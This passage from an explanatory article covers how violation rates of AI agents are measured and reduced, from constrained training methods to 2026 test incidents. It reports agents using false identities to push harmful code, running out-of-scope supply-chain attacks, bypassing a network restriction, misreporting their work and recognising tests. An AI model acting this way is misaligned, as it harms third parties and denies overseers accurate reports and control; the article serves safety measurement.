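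Wang and colleagues also give a formula for the number of recordings needed to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a predicted probability is within 10 percentage points of the truth. The household tasks need between 530 and about 100,000 recordings. Driving needs 185 to 1,016, but only for a weaker version of the guarantee that treats unrecorded moves as impossible. They acknowledge that 30 recordings are far too few in either case. An error of 10 percentage points is also 100 times the limit of 0.1%, so even a model with this guarantee could not be used to show that an agent meets such a limit.

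The guarantee also depends on the symbolic state including everything that affects what happens next. A household agent that has just read a misleading instruction may be in the same symbolic state as one that has not, even though the two may act differently. For an agent with internet access, someone would have to work out what the state needs to record before knowing what the agent might do.

### Training with a separate cost model

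Unlike a monitor, training can change what the agent tends to attempt, but it needs a cost signal for text. The best-known early method is *Safe RLHF*, which Dai, Pan and colleagues published in 2023. It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Because a single preference covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, a very helpful answer can score well despite some harm.

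Dai, Pan and colleagues asked separately which answer was more helpful and which was more harmful, and whether each answer was harmful at all. The first kind of judgement trained the reward model R, and the others trained a cost model C, whose score is above zero for harmful answers and below zero for safe ones. The language model then trained to solve

$$\max_\pi\ E[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad E[C(x,y)]+d\le 0$$

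where x is the question, y is the answer and d sets how strict the limit is. A price on violations balanced the two scores. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers to the test questions had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%.

Like any expected-cost constraint, this one limits only an average, and because safe answers score below zero, they can offset harmful ones. If 90% of answers score −1 and 10% score +5, the average is −0.4, so the model meets the constraint with d = 0 even though one answer in ten is harmful. A developer who wants to limit the share of harmful answers can replace the score with a label of 0 or 1, but the judge's false alarms then distort the limit, as they do with any count.

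In 2025, Zhang and colleagues' *SafeVLA* applied constrained training to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The models were trained in a simulator, which can label unsafe events directly from the positions of objects. An agent that sends messages and runs code has no such source of labels, because whether an action was permitted depends on what the instructions meant.

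Companies that build the largest agents describe their training in more general terms. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* attributes better behaviour in the company's September 2026 flagship model to changes ranging from the pre-training data to the grading during reinforcement learning. Grading that rewards an agent for staying within its instructions resembles the fixed penalty that Geibel and Wysotzki criticised, so the developer still has to measure how many violations remain after training.

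### Violation rates measured in 2026

Some of the first public figures for serious violations came from an accident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 test of how well seven models could attack a simulated computer network, during which AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the test system. A review found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in ten of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to win approval. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

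Two actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and all the others came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. The counts by model follow by subtraction, and the intervals use the Clopper–Pearson method:

| Model | Runs | With an unsanctioned action | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
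| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4% to 15% |

These intervals assume that the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the table shows. The overall share of 8% mainly reflects how many of the runs used Mythos 5.

The test conditions made violations more likely. AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means, although agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions. OpenAI adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they could and could not do on the internet. This makes a forbidden action harder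 to identify than a collision, though it does not excuse deceiving people. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents thought the situation was fictional.

In September, AISI switched to a simulation that could not reach real systems and tested GPT-6 Astra there before its release, again with the filters off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), 29.2% of GPT-6 Astra's runs included a completed attack on software outside the scope of the task, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that GPT-5.5 was given a smaller set of tests, so its result of zero is weaker evidence.

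AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed parts of the environment were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed such attacks. It had often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A judge that counted this reply as permission would report a lower rate. AISI regards the actions as failures to follow the instructions.

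The violation rates measured for GPT-5.6 Sol depend on the event counted and the conditions, so none of them is the model's general rate. It overstepped in 3% of the runs in the July incident and completed an attack in 6.3% of the September simulations. In AISI's study of cheating on cybersecurity tests, it attempted to cheat 12.6% of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The AISI study counted any out-of-scope or prohibited action an agent took to reach its goal, including attempts, while the September figure covers only completed attacks.

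They are even less informative about ordinary use, where the filters are on and few tasks involve attacking a network. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and cites a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. AISI found the opposite. Both findings can be right if Astra behaves better than Sol on common tasks and worse on rare, difficult ones.

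If one coding task in 10,000 resembles AISI's test, a simulation of 54,000 tasks would include about five such tasks. At AISI's rates, GPT-6 Astra would commit about 1.6 violations in those five and GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.3, a difference that chance could easily hide. A judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would also wrongly flag about 540 of the 54,000 runs. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to broad claims about a model's alignment based on tests of everyday tasks. The objection is fair for rare violations, but such tests can still show whether common ones have decreased.

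A further weakness of simulated tests, which AISI calls their main limitation, is that a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a simulation. It might act more carefully because someone is watching, or more recklessly because nothing seems real, so the measured rate could be too low or too high. Running more tests of the same kind would not show which.

### What developers did with the results

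On 28 September 2026, the day AISI published its simulated tests, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated version it had planned for October. OpenAI based the decision on its own tests of the new version. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and tended to exceed its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on reporting its work.

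The same model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it is still difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Constrained training tries to settle this conflict between reward and cost. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says OpenAI planned to look for the cause, keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. The press accounts give no numerical limit on violations, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model was from passing.

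OpenAI had already suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after a separate incident, which did not involve GPT-6.1 Astra. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to work offline got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later.

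AISI changed its own tests as well. It had found the July incident through general security monitoring, three days after the behaviour began. It is now adding monitoring that can block an action during a test, along with finer controls on internet access. It also plans to check that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had recently resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. A developer can impose this restriction without estimating how often an agent would misuse the internet, but it works only if the agent cannot get around it. It also cannot protect users who want an agent to work online.

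*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes and criticises OpenAI's safety report on the new model. The report says the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The model was more likely to omit known obstacles from its accounts of its work, a problem similar to one of those that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If an agent recognised 80% of its tests and committed no violations in them, but otherwise behaved as it does in use, a true violation rate of 1% would appear as 0.2% in the tests.
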